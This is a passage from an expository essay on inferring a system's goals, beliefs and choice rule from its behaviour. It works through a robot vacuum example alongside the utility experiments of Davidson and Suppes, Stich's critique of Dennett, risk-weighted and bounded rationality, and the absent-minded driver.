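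Maurice and Mauricette would choose differently if all three options were available at once. Maurice should go to Rome, because staying at home would be cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering. Mauricette should go mountaineering, because Rome would make her homesick when she could have stayed at home. An observer who knew only what each of them chose from every pair could not tell which prediction applied to which person.

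## Assigning utilities to outcomes

After deciding which outcomes to distinguish, the observer has to decide how much the system wants each one. People usually describe what a machine wants as a goal. The owner of the robot vacuum cleaner might say that it wants to recharge, sooner if possible. This goal ranks quick docking above slow docking and slow docking above being stranded, but it doesn't specify by how much.

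The distances between utilities can change the prediction even when the ranking of outcomes stays the same. So far slow docking has had a utility of 7. If its utility is 9 instead, the direct route still has an expected utility of 8, but the long way now has 9, so the observer should predict that the robot will take the long way. At a credence of 0.8 that the hall door is open, the robot should take the direct route if the utility of slow docking is below 8 and the long way if the utility is above 8. The goal is compatible with any utility for slow docking between 0 and 10, and so with either route.

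If the robot knew whether the door was open or blocked, a ranking of the outcomes would be enough. It would be choosing between quick and slow docking if the door was open, and between slow docking and being stranded if it was blocked. When the robot is unsure, it has to weigh a chance of the best outcome against a chance of the worst, so the observer needs numerical utilities.

### Measuring utility with gambles

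John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem suggests a way to find the missing number. The observer assigns utilities to the best and worst outcomes, 10 for quick docking and 0 for being stranded, and looks for a gamble between them that the robot likes as much as slow docking. Suppose the owner fits the hall door with a motor that opens it at random, with a probability the robot knows. The robot takes the long way when the probability is 0.5 and the direct route when it is 0.9. The owner tries values in between and finds that the robot has no preference at 0.7. The direct route is then worth (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 0) = 7, so slow docking is also worth 7. If the robot were indifferent at 0.9 instead, slow docking would be worth 9.

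This method only locates an outcome relative to two others, so it can't provide the first two numbers. As before, 10 and 0 are a convention, and any other pair would do as long as the better outcome gets the larger number. Buchak therefore doesn't count the zero point as a real fact about an agent's utilities. A utility of 0 doesn't mean the robot is neutral about being stranded, and nobody can compare the robot's numbers with its owner's to learn whether the robot wants to dock more than the owner wants a clean floor.

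With only three outcomes, a single point of indifference will always produce a number, even if no utilities could explain how the robot chooses between other gambles. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, insist that an experimenter has not measured utility until further choices have confirmed the spacing between the numbers. Suppose the robot likes a fourth outcome, very slow docking, exactly as much as a 0.35 chance of quick docking and a 0.65 chance of being stranded. Very slow docking is then worth 3.5, half as much as slow docking at 7. The robot should therefore also be indifferent between very slow docking and an even chance of slow docking or being stranded. If it clearly prefers one to the other, the numbers 3.5 and 7 don't measure what it wants.

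### Where an observer can find utilities

Few observers will run an experiment to find out what a system wants, so most have to get utilities from somewhere else. Dennett's rule for attributing desires starts with biological needs. In the version that Stich quotes, evolved systems want things such as food, security, health and power, and also whatever they believe will further these ends "in appropriate measure". An observer would need to know what measure is appropriate in order to assign numbers, and the rule doesn't specify it. For example, a mouse needs both food and safety, but this doesn't settle how much danger it will accept for a piece of cheese.

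Inferring people's desires from their needs can also give the wrong desires. Stich gives three examples. Jones, a successful writer in good health with many friends, wants to die and eventually takes his own life. Smith knows that a taste of chocolate will give him painful hives for a week, but he stares at a chocolate bar at the checkout for a minute, then buys and eats it. Brown collects spiders, although they are worth nothing and he doesn't find them very pretty. He dislikes hot weather but arranges to spend his holiday in Nevada hunting for a species that lives only in the desert.

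Stich considers the desires of Jones and Smith irrational. He thinks that word is much too strong for Brown, but still finds it implausible that Brown ought to want the spider. If a system's desires are by definition those it ought to have, nobody can correctly say that Brown wants it. Stich takes this as an objection to Dennett's concept of desire. The cases also show how much an observer would miss by relying on needs to predict behaviour, since Brown's needs give no reason to expect Brown in Nevada.

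In a passage Stich quotes, Dennett says that when a prediction fails, people first look for adjustments in what the system knows or in its "goal weightings", and only later question its rationality. An observer who hears about Nevada can give spiders more weight, and may then predict Brown's next holiday correctly. But the observer infers that weight from Brown's past behaviour, not from his biological needs.

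A robot vacuum cleaner has no biological needs, but its owner can infer utilities from its designer's purpose. If the manual says that the robot should avoid running out of charge even if this causes some delay, the owner might reasonably give slow docking a utility of 9 and predict that the robot will take the long way. But the programmers may have implemented this purpose badly. Perhaps the software subtracts so many points for each minute of delay that slow docking has a utility of only 7 on the same scale. The robot will then take the direct route, against its designer's wishes. To predict what the robot will do, the owner needs utilities that fit the program, including its mistakes.

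Some systems can also report their preferences. A robot's app may display "Returning to dock as soon as possible", but the manufacturer wrote that message, and it may appear whichever route the software ranks highest. People's reports are more informative, but a sincere report can be mistaken, as it might be when Smith says at breakfast that he has given up chocolate. Even an honest and accurate report usually gives only a ranking of outcomes, and Buchak doubts that people can discover their precise utilities by introspection.

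Inferring utilities from past choices avoids the problem of insincere or vague reports, but some choices are mistakes. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, not that he wants to cheat. An observer who treated every choice as evidence of desire would conclude that the boy wanted to cheat, and would wrongly expect him never to hand back too much. Choices between a gamble and a sure thing can also mislead, because some people enjoy gambling for its own sake, and an experimenter could mistake this enjoyment for a high utility of the prize.

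### Separating desires from beliefs

Even a choice made without any mistake depends on what the system believes as well as on what it wants. Suppose the owner has watched the robot take the direct route and wants to work out its credence and its utility for slow docking. Both of these attributions fit:

| Credence that the door is open | Utility of slow docking | Direct route | Long way |
|---|---|---|---|
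| 0.8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |

The first robot is fairly confident about the door and in some hurry to dock, while the second is almost certain about the door and hardly minds a delay. Many other combinations of credence and utility also fit, because the robot will take the direct route whenever its credence is greater than a tenth of its utility for slow docking. Finding that the robot was exactly indifferent would narrow the combinations to those where its credence equals a tenth of that utility, such as 0.7 with 7 or 0.9 with 9, but it wouldn't identify one of them.

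The difference matters when the robots' beliefs change. If both robots learn that the chance of an open door is 0.85, the direct route is worth 8.5 to each. The first will still take it, because it values the long way at only 7, but the second will switch to the long way, which it values at 9.

The philosopher Donald Davidson later asked, given only someone's choices, "how can we work out both his beliefs and his values?" Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson’s Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, calls this problem the epistemic interdependence of subjective probabilities and utilities. If we know either the probabilities or the utilities, we can compute the other from the person's choices.

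The first laboratory measurement of utility had this difficulty. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered nine Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard bets in which they could lose five cents or win some larger amount. The participants knew the odds and had a card showing whether each bet was favourable on average, but none of them always chose the option with the higher average payment. Mosteller and Nogee assumed that the participants' credences matched the odds and used their utilities for money to explain these choices. As Davidson and colleagues point out, they could equally well have assumed that each extra cent had the same utility and used the same data to calculate how the participants' credences differed from the odds.

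*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) notes that researchers who infer a machine's goal from its behaviour usually treat its environment as known. In the paper's framework, an observer attributes a goal and an environment together and can't easily separate them.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues against the behavioural reading of preference, which economists call revealed preference theory, because choices also depend on beliefs. Romeo, for example, kills himself because he wrongly believes Juliet is dead. His choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her, even though that life was available. Hausman concludes that preferences can't be defined by choices alone. His own view, as Thoma reports it, is that preferring one option to another means judging it better after considering everything relevant.

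Thoma's requirement that options fit what the agent believes about them answers this objection, because Romeo believed he was choosing between death and a life without Juliet, and he preferred death. But the requirement doesn't help an observer who is still trying to find out what the agent believes. To describe the robot's direct route as the robot understands it, the observer has to say how likely the robot thinks the route is to end in quick docking, which is one of the two unknown numbers.

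### Utilities that vary with the state

Savage's method infers the robot's credences from whether it prefers an offer of a full charge if the door is open or a full charge if the door is blocked. This works only if a full charge is worth the same to the robot in both states. If a full charge were worth more when the door is open, the robot could prefer the first offer while considering the two states equally likely.

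The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 how hard it is to rule this out. In a simplified version of their example about bets in dollars and yen, a dollar will buy either 100 or 150 yen tomorrow, and a traveller is indifferent between receiving a dollar if the rate is 100 yen and receiving a dollar if it is 150. If a dollar is worth the same to the traveller in both cases, the traveller's credence in each rate is 0.5.

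An observer who thinks in yen would get a different answer. The traveller must also be indifferent between 100 yen at the first rate and 150 yen at the second, since either amount can be exchanged for a dollar. If each yen is worth the same at both rates, the traveller's credence in the first rate has to be 0.6, because 0.6 × 100 = 0.4 × 150. Each observer has assumed that the currency they think in keeps its value. Both descriptions fit all the traveller's choices between bets, so an observer can't tell from those choices which currency keeps its value for the traveller.

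The same problem allowed the alternative description of the vacuum cleaner, in which its credence is only 0.5 but slow docking is worth 11.2 if the door is open and 2.8 if it is blocked. More bets on the door wouldn't distinguish the two descriptions, but giving the robot some control over the door might. Suppose the hall floor is wet, so the robot has to go the long way, but it can first use some charge to signal its owner to open the door. If the usual description is right, the robot has no reason to signal, because slow docking is worth 7 whether the door is open or blocked. If the alternative is right, opening the door raises the value of the long way from an average of 7 to 11.2, so the robot should signal if the charge it uses is worth less than 4.2.

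This test also assumes something about the robot's beliefs, since a robot that doesn't expect its owner to respond won't signal in either case. Another solution depends on the choice rule. Mononen shows in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that choices can often uniquely identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities if the agent does not maximise expected utility. An observer who assumes that the agent does maximise it therefore can't use this solution.

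### The Stanford experiments

In the first half of 1954, the philosophers Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried to measure both quantities in the same people. They published the full work as a book, *Decision Making*, in 1957. Suppes recalls in *Memories of Donald Davidson* that neither he nor Davidson had run an experiment before.

One experimental method for assigning utilities comes from Frank Ramsey. The first step is to find an event that a person considers as likely to happen as not. Suppose someone is offered a gamble that wins 13 cents if the event happens and loses 7 cents if it doesn't, and another with the two results swapped. If the person is indifferent between the gambles, and remains so when the amounts change, their credence in the event must be one half. The experimenter can discover this without knowing how much the person wants 13 cents.

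The event was hard to find. The experimenters tried heads and tails, odd and even numbers on a die, and matching and non-matching pairs of coins, but most people favoured one side. They finally had a die made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, and two more dice with different syllables. All participants treated the two syllables on each die as equally likely, to within a cent. The meaningless syllables also made it more plausible that a win would be worth the same whichever one came up.

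The participants were nineteen male students who had answered an advertisement for jobs such as stapling at a dollar an hour. When the students arrived, the experimenters told them somebody had cancelled and offered them a place in an experiment instead. They would receive two dollars for two hours and gamble with it. If they lost everything, they would have to staple without pay for the remaining time. Only one person refused. Without telling the students, the experimenters had promised the employment service that nobody would average less than two dollars a session.

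When each gamble has two equally likely outcomes, a person who maximises expected utility is indifferent between two gambles if the utilities of their outcomes have the same sum. The experimenters gave losing 4 cents a utility of −1 and winning 6 cents a utility of 1. They then offered students a choice between a certain loss of 4 cents and a gamble on a die that would either win 6 cents or lose more than 4 cents, and varied the size of the larger loss. The certain loss has a utility of −1 however the die lands, so its sum is −2. If a student was indifferent when the larger loss was 11 cents, losing 11 cents had a utility of −3 for that student, because 1 − 3 = −2. The experimenters used this amount in further gambles to find the amounts with utilities of 3, −5 and 5.

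The students had to choose one gamble each time, so the experimenters could only find the points at which they switched. They reported each amount as a range in cents. Two of the students differed a good deal:

| | Utility −5 | Utility −1 | Utility 1 | Utility 3 | Utility 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who goes by average money | −24 | −4 | 6 | 16 | 26 |
| Subject 1 | −18 to −15 | −4 | 6 | 11 to 12 | 14 to 18 |
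| Subject 9 | −35 to −29 | −4 | 6 | 16 to 18 | 43 to 50 |

Both students had the same goal of getting more money, but their gains had to grow at very different rates to produce equal increases in utility. Going from a loss of 4 cents to a gain of 6 cents raised utility by two units. Two more increases of that size took Subject 1 to a gain of at most 18 cents and Subject 9 to a gain of at least 43 cents.

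These numbers predicted choices that the experimenters hadn't used to calculate them. In one test, Subject 1 chose between two gambles on a die. The first would lose 4 cents or win an amount *x*, and the second would win 6 or 11 cents. Someone who went by average money would switch to the first gamble when *x* rose above 21 cents. The utilities implied a switch between 14 and 18 cents, and Subject 1 switched in that range. Fifteen of the nineteen students passed all the experimenters' checks of this kind. For twelve of the fifteen, equal amounts of money did not have equal utility.

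Two of the four students who failed were reluctant to gamble with their pay. The other two were very tense, asked for advice and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically. The experimenters couldn't point to a particular choice as the mistake, because a failed check shows only that a student's choices don't all fit together.

Eight students repeated the utility measurements after a few days or weeks. Three of them reproduced their earlier results exactly, and the new ranges overlapped the old ones in 42 of 48 comparisons. This suggests that past choices can help predict future ones, at least when the stakes are a few cents.

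With the utilities in hand, the experimenters could measure credences in other events. They used a die that could land on only four sides, so each had a real chance of one quarter. Suppose a student is indifferent between two gambles on one of these sides. The first has a utility of 3 if that side comes up and −1 otherwise, and the second has −3 if it comes up and 1 otherwise. If *s* is the student's credence in that side, then:

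3s − (1 − s) = −3s + (1 − s)

The solution is *s* = 0.25. The experimenters tested seven students with three pairs of gambles each, and for five of them the three ranges were compatible. Four of these five had a credence below 0.25. Subject 5's, for example, was between 0.19 and 0.21. The experimenters warned against attaching much importance to so few results, but they had separated credence from utility without assuming that people believed the true odds. *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* (Davidson and Suppes, 1956) sets out the theory behind the method.

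The method has limits that matter outside the laboratory. The experimenters had to adjust the prizes until they were equally spaced, which is easy with money but hard with most other outcomes. With a robot, they might vary the minutes of delay before it docks. Each offer also depended on earlier answers, so the students could notice that the experimenter was looking for their switching point. The first measurement compared a gamble with a certain loss, so a liking for gambling could distort everything that followed. The experimenters had to correct for this with a third of the students, usually by one cent.

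### What Davidson concluded

At the time of these results, in Lee's interpretation, Davidson treated the assumption that people maximise expected utility as a deliberate simplification, like a physicist's frictionless plane, which experimenters could make more realistic as evidence came in. Lee reports that the model's failures of prediction led Davidson to give up experimental psychology and to adopt a much stronger view of rationality, as a condition for interpreting anyone as having beliefs and desires. In the introduction to *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) describes his essay "Psychology as Philosophy" as stressing the central importance of "a normative concept of rationality" in attributing such attitudes.

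Davidson also concluded that decision theory left out part of the problem. Experimenters describe gambles in words and have to assume that people understand them as intended. When a change of wording changes a choice, the experimenter needs to know whether the person wants something different or has understood the offer differently. So Davidson thought that an observer had to work out beliefs, desires and the meanings of words together. The owner of a robot vacuum has a similar difficulty when it responds oddly to a command, because its software may treat "dock now" as "dock when this room is finished".

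More than two decades after the experiments, Suppes wrote in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* that his views about psychology, and about science in general, diverged from Davidson's. An observer can accept the Stanford measurements without accepting Davidson's later philosophy, but every utility and credence came from an equation that holds only if the student maximises expected utility. A student who followed a different rule could also have given answers that produced numbers, and the experimenters would have had no reason to doubt those numbers until a check failed.

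## Choosing the rule that links beliefs and desires to action

An observer has to assume a choice rule before predicting what a robot will do, just as the Stanford experimenters had to assume one before measuring what a student wanted. Two observers who agree on every number in the robot vacuum cleaner's table can still predict different routes if they assume different choice rules.

### Attitudes to risk

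If the robot maximises expected utility, its credence of 0.8 that the hall door is open leads it to take the direct route, which has an expected utility of 8, against 7 for the long way. But its designers might have programmed it to follow maximin, the rule of picking the action whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome is being stranded (0) on the direct route and slow docking (7) on the long way, so the robot would take the long way. It would do the same with a credence of 0.99 that the door is open, because maximin ignores how likely the worst outcome is.

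Buchak's risk-weighted rule falls between the two. It multiplies each improvement on the worst outcome by a weight r(p) that depends on the improvement's probability *p*. With r(p) = p², the direct route is worth 0 + 0.8² × 10 = 6.4 and the long way is still worth 7, so the robot takes the long way. It would need a credence above about 0.84 to take the direct route, instead of 0.7. With r(p) = p, the rule is the same as maximising expected utility.

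The choice of rule also interacts with the action set. If the robot can check the door first, which is worth 9.5 if the door is open and 6.5 if it is blocked, the scores are:

| Rule | Direct route | Long way | Check first | Prediction from two routes | Prediction if it can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 8 | 7 | 8.9 | Direct route | Check first |
| Maximin | 0 | 7 | 6.5 | Long way | Long way |
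| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 6.4 | 7 | 8.42 | Long way | Check first |

With two routes, an observer can't tell the risk-weighted robot from the maximin one. Letting the robot check the door separates them.

It would be hard to call the risk-weighted robot irrational just because it is cautious. Buchak argues that maximising expected utility is one of a class of norms, any of which an agent may adopt. On this view, an agent's attitude to risk is up to it, like its credences and utilities. An observer who assumes only that the robot is rational must still choose between the first and third rows of the table.

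Many people's choices don't fit the expected utility rule. Maurice Allais's famous example from 1953 begins with the choice that Thoma and Weisberg use, between a certain million dollars and a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. In a second choice, between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million, many of the same people prefer the chance of five million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of a million removed from each. Removing the same chance from both options can't reverse the preference under expected utility, but it can under the risk-weighted rule. That rule ranks the certain million higher in the first pair, but with the same utilities it scores the 11% chance of one million at 0.0121 and the 10% chance of five million at 0.02.

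Buchak distinguishes theorists who want to discover an agent's beliefs and desires from those who want to describe or predict behaviour. The second group, mostly psychologists and economists, have largely given up expected utility as a model of real people. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, for example, people first simplify their options with rules of thumb, and someone led to expect 2,000 dollars treats anything less as a loss. Buchak adapts an example from Savage, in which a man would add 200 dollars to the price of a new car to get a radio, but wouldn't pay 200 dollars to have one installed in a cheaper car without one. Someone trying to find out how much he wants a radio may treat one of these choices as a lapse, but a car dealer predicting what he will buy should expect both.

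### Ties, incomparable options and noise

Even when the observer knows the rule, the rule may not select a single action. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, study when a goal and an environment determine a system's policy, meaning what it would do after every possible sequence of inputs. They require that one policy be better than all the others. In their framework the goal is to succeed at least once, and they prove that the best policy is not unique if the system can become certain of having succeeded, because what it does afterwards makes no difference. If the only goal the observer attributes to the vacuum cleaner is to reach its dock once, the attribution doesn't predict anything it does after docking. The best policy also isn't unique if some input is impossible. If the observer assumes that nothing ever blocks the long way, the attribution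 can't predict what the vacuum cleaner will do when it meets a suitcase there.

Options can also be incomparable, which looks like a tie, except that slightly improving one option may not create a preference for it. Suppose one robot has a credence of exactly 0.7 that the door is open, so both routes are worth 7. A second robot's credence is only "between 0.6 and 0.8", so its direct route is worth between 6 and 8, and it has no preference between that route and the long way, which is worth 7. Now the owner clears some shoes off the long way, which raises the utility of slow docking to 7.1. The first robot will take the long way, but the second still has no preference, because 7.1 is also between 6 and 8.

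Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people without precise information about probabilities don't choose as if they had a single credence for each state. As Buchak points out, anyone who accepts this has to explain how such people decide. One option is to value each action at its lowest expected utility across the range of probabilities. The direct route is then worth 6, and the second robot takes the long way. If the robot's software has no such rule, the robot will still do something, perhaps take whichever route comes first in its list. The observer can find out what it does by reading the program or watching the robot, but not by working out what would be rational.

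People and some machines also choose differently on different occasions when nothing relevant seems to have changed. A common way to model this is the softmax rule, which gives every action some probability and gives better actions more:

Pr(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ_b exp(β × EU(b))

*Pr(a)* is the observer's probability that the system will do *a*, and the sum runs over every action *b* in the action set. The number β is the system's sensitivity to differences in expected utility. At β = 0 the system picks at random, and as β grows it becomes more likely to pick the best action. With β = 1 and expected utilities of 8 and 7, the robot takes the direct route with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73.

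Multiplying all the utilities by 10 doesn't change which action is best, but it raises the difference between the routes from 1 to 10. Under softmax with β still at 1, the probability of the direct route then rises above 0.999. Reducing β to 0.1 would return it to 0.73. So β can't be interpreted until the observer has fixed the utility scale, and two observers who report "β = 1" may be making quite different predictions.

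Softmax, like picking at random, makes the prediction depend on how finely the observer describes the actions. With β = 1 and three actions worth 8.9, 8 and 7, the robot checks the door with probability 0.64. If the observer splits the direct route into two actions, following the left wall and following the right wall, this probability falls to 0.51.

Behaviour can also vary for reasons other than this kind of noise. Herbert Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, describes experiments in which people guess the next symbol in a random sequence of 70% Xs and 30% Os, with a reward for each correct guess. Always guessing X would be right 70% of the time, but almost nobody does this. People guess X about 70% of the time, so they are right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Simon thinks they are looking for a pattern. An observer could choose a β that also produces 70%, but this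 model predicts that doubling the reward would raise the figure to about 84%, whereas people looking for a pattern might well keep guessing X about 70% of the time.

### Stich's objection from error

Stich thinks systematic mistakes like the one people make in Simon's example are a serious problem for Dennett. He blames the lemonade boy's wrong change on bad arithmetic, not on a belief that a quarter is worth 23 cents. He therefore thinks Dennett is "just wrong" that people adjust the beliefs and goals they attribute to a system before they question its rationality.

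Stich finds two answers in Dennett's work. One, which he calls the hard line, keeps the assumption of perfect rationality and treats errors as outside the scope of the intentional stance. Dennett accepted that people predict one another's lapses, as when a chess player says that an opponent will forget about the knight once the queen moves. But he considered these predictions loose generalisations about human frailty, which would belong to the design or physical stance if anyone supported them rigorously. Stich objects that one can coherently say that a man has miscalculated his bank balance.

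In another of Stich's examples, Oscar is a safety engineer whose job is to stop factory operations that might cause an explosion. His data entailed an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of danger, but nobody could have known about the entailment until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months after the accident. An observer who assumed that Oscar believed everything his data entailed would have wrongly predicted that he would stop the operation.

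Stich contrasts Oscar with Otto, whose only task is to memorise instructions such as ordering an evacuation when a red light flashes. If Otto sees the light, remembers the instruction and does nothing, people do look for a hidden motive. Stich thinks the difference is that we can imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's. He also doubts that evolution guarantees rationality. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every similar food will have many false beliefs, but it may survive better than one that reasons more carefully.

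The soft line starts from perfect rationality and then adds the particular defects of memory or reasoning that best predict the system's behaviour. Dennett considered something like this, but compared it to an "Official Tolerance Rule" in chess, under which a game with up to *k* illegal moves would still be legal. He later accepted that people rely on what they have learned about one another's errors, but insisted that this knowledge is "laid over a fundamental generative and normative framework". The chess comparison is a good objection to a definition of belief, which needs some principled limit on how much error to allow, but it has less force against a prediction, which only requires knowing which errors this system makes.

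Some of these examples don't count against Dennett, because he refused to define rationality. He didn't equate it with believing everything one's beliefs entail, so he could call Oscar rational. But then we can no longer predict whether Oscar will stop the operation by assuming that he is rational. Stich would drop the ideal and have us compare other people with ourselves. This works well for the boy, since most of us have got a sum wrong, but a vacuum cleaner's errors may be unlike any of ours.

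Suppose a programming fault makes the robot skip the "door blocked" column when it adds up each route's value. If *p* is its credence that the door is open, it scores the direct route at 10*p* and the long way at 7*p*, so it takes the direct route whenever *p* is above zero. Its owner thinks *p* is 0.6 and expects it to go the long way, but it takes the direct route. An owner who first revised the beliefs they attribute to the robot would conclude that *p* must be above 0.7. An owner who suspected a fault could explain the behaviour without changing their estimate of *p*. If the door is then shut almost every day for a month, the first owner will expect the robot to have learned to go the long way, while the second will expect it to keep taking the direct route.

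### Law-like rules

Datteri argues that an observer can attribute beliefs and desires without assuming rationality. The observer could instead assume a rule, such as that the robot turns towards room X if it wants to recharge and believes the dock is there. This predicts the same turn towards the kitchen as the intentional stance does. The rule may well be sensible for a robot to follow, but the observer doesn't need to think so to use it.

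He illustrates this with a rule for forming beliefs. Under this rule, whenever a robot believes one thing, and believes that the first implies a second, it comes to believe the second. If it believes that today is Friday and that Friday is laundry day, an observer can predict that it will believe today is laundry day. The prediction would be just as good if this inference were "the hallmark of irrationality". An observer could equally well use the reverse rule, under which a robot that believes it is laundry day concludes that it is Friday, because a robot might commit this fallacy reliably.

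Observers who use such law-like rules may expect behaviour that the rationality assumption would not suggest, for instance that under certain conditions the robot will turn away from the kitchen, slow down, or spin round once and stop. Datteri concedes that a defender of rationality could explain the first of these by adding a belief, such as that there is a more powerful dock in the dining room. He suggests that attributing mental states together with law-like rules amounts to a "mentalistic design stance", which Dennett doesn't explicitly discuss. Datteri thinks ordinary people are likely to take this stance towards robots, because they know that robots are designed machines, but whether they do is an open empirical question.

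The rationality assumption seems to add most when the system meets a situation that nobody wrote a rule for. If the owner installs a second dock in the bedroom, Datteri's rule predicts both that the robot will turn towards the kitchen and that it will turn towards the bedroom. The rule also doesn't predict which route the robot will take when the hall door may be shut. An observer who expects the robot to maximise expected utility can handle both cases with the same formula, after adding a row to the table or changing a credence. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett similarly thinks that talk of beliefs and desires is justified only if it unifies behaviour that otherwise has nothing in common and allows predictions that we couldn't make without it. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, discusses Ringen's point that principles about a system's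 goals predict how it will respond to new circumstances, and adds that no real system conforms to them completely.

An observer who adopts the law-like rule "the robot takes the action with the highest expected utility" can predict the robot's action from its beliefs and desires, whether or not maximising expected utility is rational. The idea of rationality gives the observer a reason to try this rule first, before studying the robot. The reason is good if someone designed or trained the robot to do well in the situation it now faces. It is weaker if the situation is unlike anything the designers considered, because the robot may then keep following a simple rule that no longer serves its goals.

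### Bounded rationality

An observer can assume that a system does the best it can within specified limits. In *Is human cognition adaptive?* (2011, first published in 1991), Anderson proposed a method for this called rational analysis. The observer specifies the system's goals, builds a formal model of its environment that includes only the features the system has access to, and makes minimal assumptions about its computational limits, such as a small memory or a penalty for each option it considers. The observer then works out the best behaviour under these assumptions, compares it with the evidence, and revises the theory if the prediction fails.

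For the vacuum cleaner, the goal is to dock, the environment is a flat whose hall door is sometimes shut, and the limit might be how many trips the robot can remember. Given the same record of trips as before, the direct route is best if the robot can remember ten trips, but the long way is best if it can remember only five. If the observer assumed a memory of five and the robot takes the direct route, the observer revises the goal, the environment or the memory limit.

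A goal in Anderson's sense is not a desire. As Datteri explains, a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature without wanting anything, and rational analysis does not specify the process that produces the best behaviour. Anderson says that his predictions come from the statistical structure of the environment and not from an assumed structure of the mind. Some of his critics replied that nobody can identify a system's computational limits without considering its internal mechanisms. They seem to be right about the vacuum cleaner, since an observer could not tell from the flat that the robot remembers only five trips.

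Simon distinguishes two kinds of rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational if it is appropriate to the system's goals under the given conditions and constraints, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. To predict substantively rational behaviour, an observer needs to know only the system's goals and environment. Simon's example is finding the cheapest diet that contains enough protein, vitamins and minerals. Given the prices and nutritional contents of the foods, anyone who solves the problem correctly should reach the same minimum cost, whatever method they use.

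The method matters when the best answer is hard to find. Simon's example is a travelling salesman looking for the shortest route through many cities. He thought there were too many possible routes for any computer to solve problems of real size. Computers have since found the shortest route through tens of thousands of points, but a cheap robot vacuum cleaner may not run such a program. There are about 479 million possible orders for cleaning 12 rooms, and its software may just send it to the nearest dirty room each time. An observer who expected it to follow the shortest route would then often predict the wrong room.

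Simon reports that expert chess players seldom consider as many as 100 branches before they move. They stop searching when they find a move that is good enough, which he calls satisficing. To predict a satisficer's choice, the observer needs to know what the satisficer counts as good enough and the order in which it considers its options. Suppose the vacuum cleaner accepts the first route with an expected utility of at least 6.5. Both the long way and the direct route are good enough, so it takes whichever it considers first. If it requires at least 7.5, only the direct route is good enough, so it takes that route in either order.

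### The absent-minded driver

McGregor and colleagues describe two formal approaches to bounded rationality. A theorist can subtract a penalty for thinking or remembering from the utilities, or can look for the best policy that the system can carry out. The second approach can produce surprising predictions, as in a problem that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997.

A driver's route has two intersections that look the same, and at the second the driver won't remember having passed the first. Exiting at the first is worth 0, exiting at the second is worth 4, and continuing past both is worth 1. A driver who could remember would continue at the first and exit at the second, for 4. The absent-minded driver can't do this, because it requires acting differently at intersections the driver can't tell apart. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1.

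The driver can do better by choosing at random. If *p* is the probability of continuing at each intersection, there is a probability of *p*² of continuing past both and *p*(1 − *p*) of exiting at the second. The forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver* gives the expected payoff:

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is greatest at *p* = 2/3, where it is 4/3. To achieve this, the driver has to make a fresh random choice at each intersection. Tossing a coin once at the start, to decide between always exiting and always continuing, could never give an expected payoff above 1.

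Under softmax, a system chooses at random because it is imperfectly sensitive to utility, whereas the driver does so because randomness is part of the best policy available. The observer should therefore predict that the driver will continue with probability 2/3, and more information about the driver's beliefs and desires would not make this prediction definite. If the driver had one bit of memory, it could record having passed the first intersection, and the observer could then make a definite prediction.

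Piccione and Rubinstein thought the problem contained a paradox, because the driver seems to have a reason to change the plan after reaching an intersection. A driver following the plan always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so the driver might have a credence of 3/5 in being at the first. If the driver holds this credence fixed and recalculates, assuming that any new probability will apply at both intersections, the expected payoff is 3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*), which is greatest at *p* = 1/3.

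Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the two stages differ but are not inconsistent. The recalculation changes if the driver can choose only what to do at the present intersection and expects to follow the plan at the other. Continuing from the first intersection is then worth (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 4) = 2, so continuing now is worth (3/5 × 2) + (2/5 × 1) = 1.6. Exiting now is worth (3/5 × 0) + (2/5 × 4), which is also 1.6. The driver has no reason to depart from the plan, but because the two actions tie, the calculation at the intersection doesn't by itself predict a 2/3 probability of continuing. To predict that, the observer also has to know that the driver made the plan at the start and is still following it.

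## Why any behaviour looks rational when nothing is fixed in advance

If an observer can choose a system's goal, beliefs and choice rule after watching it, they can make anything it does look rational. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner spins round three times at the hall door and then drives into a wall. The observer can say that it wanted to do exactly that, or that it believed something terrible would happen otherwise. Both attributions fit the behaviour, but neither would have helped anyone predict it.

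### A goal for every deterministic policy

McGregor and colleagues stated this worry formally as a theorem. In their framework, a system produces an action and receives a sensor reading at each time step. They assume the observer knows the system's whole policy (its response to every possible sequence of readings), far more than anyone could learn by watching a robot for a few weeks.

The observer then attributes an environment to the system. The environment responds to each action with a sensor reading and a signal, hidden from the system, that shows whether success has occurred. A policy is optimal for an environment if no other policy is more likely to produce success at least once. The attributed environment covers both the system's goal and its beliefs, and it may be nothing like the real flat.

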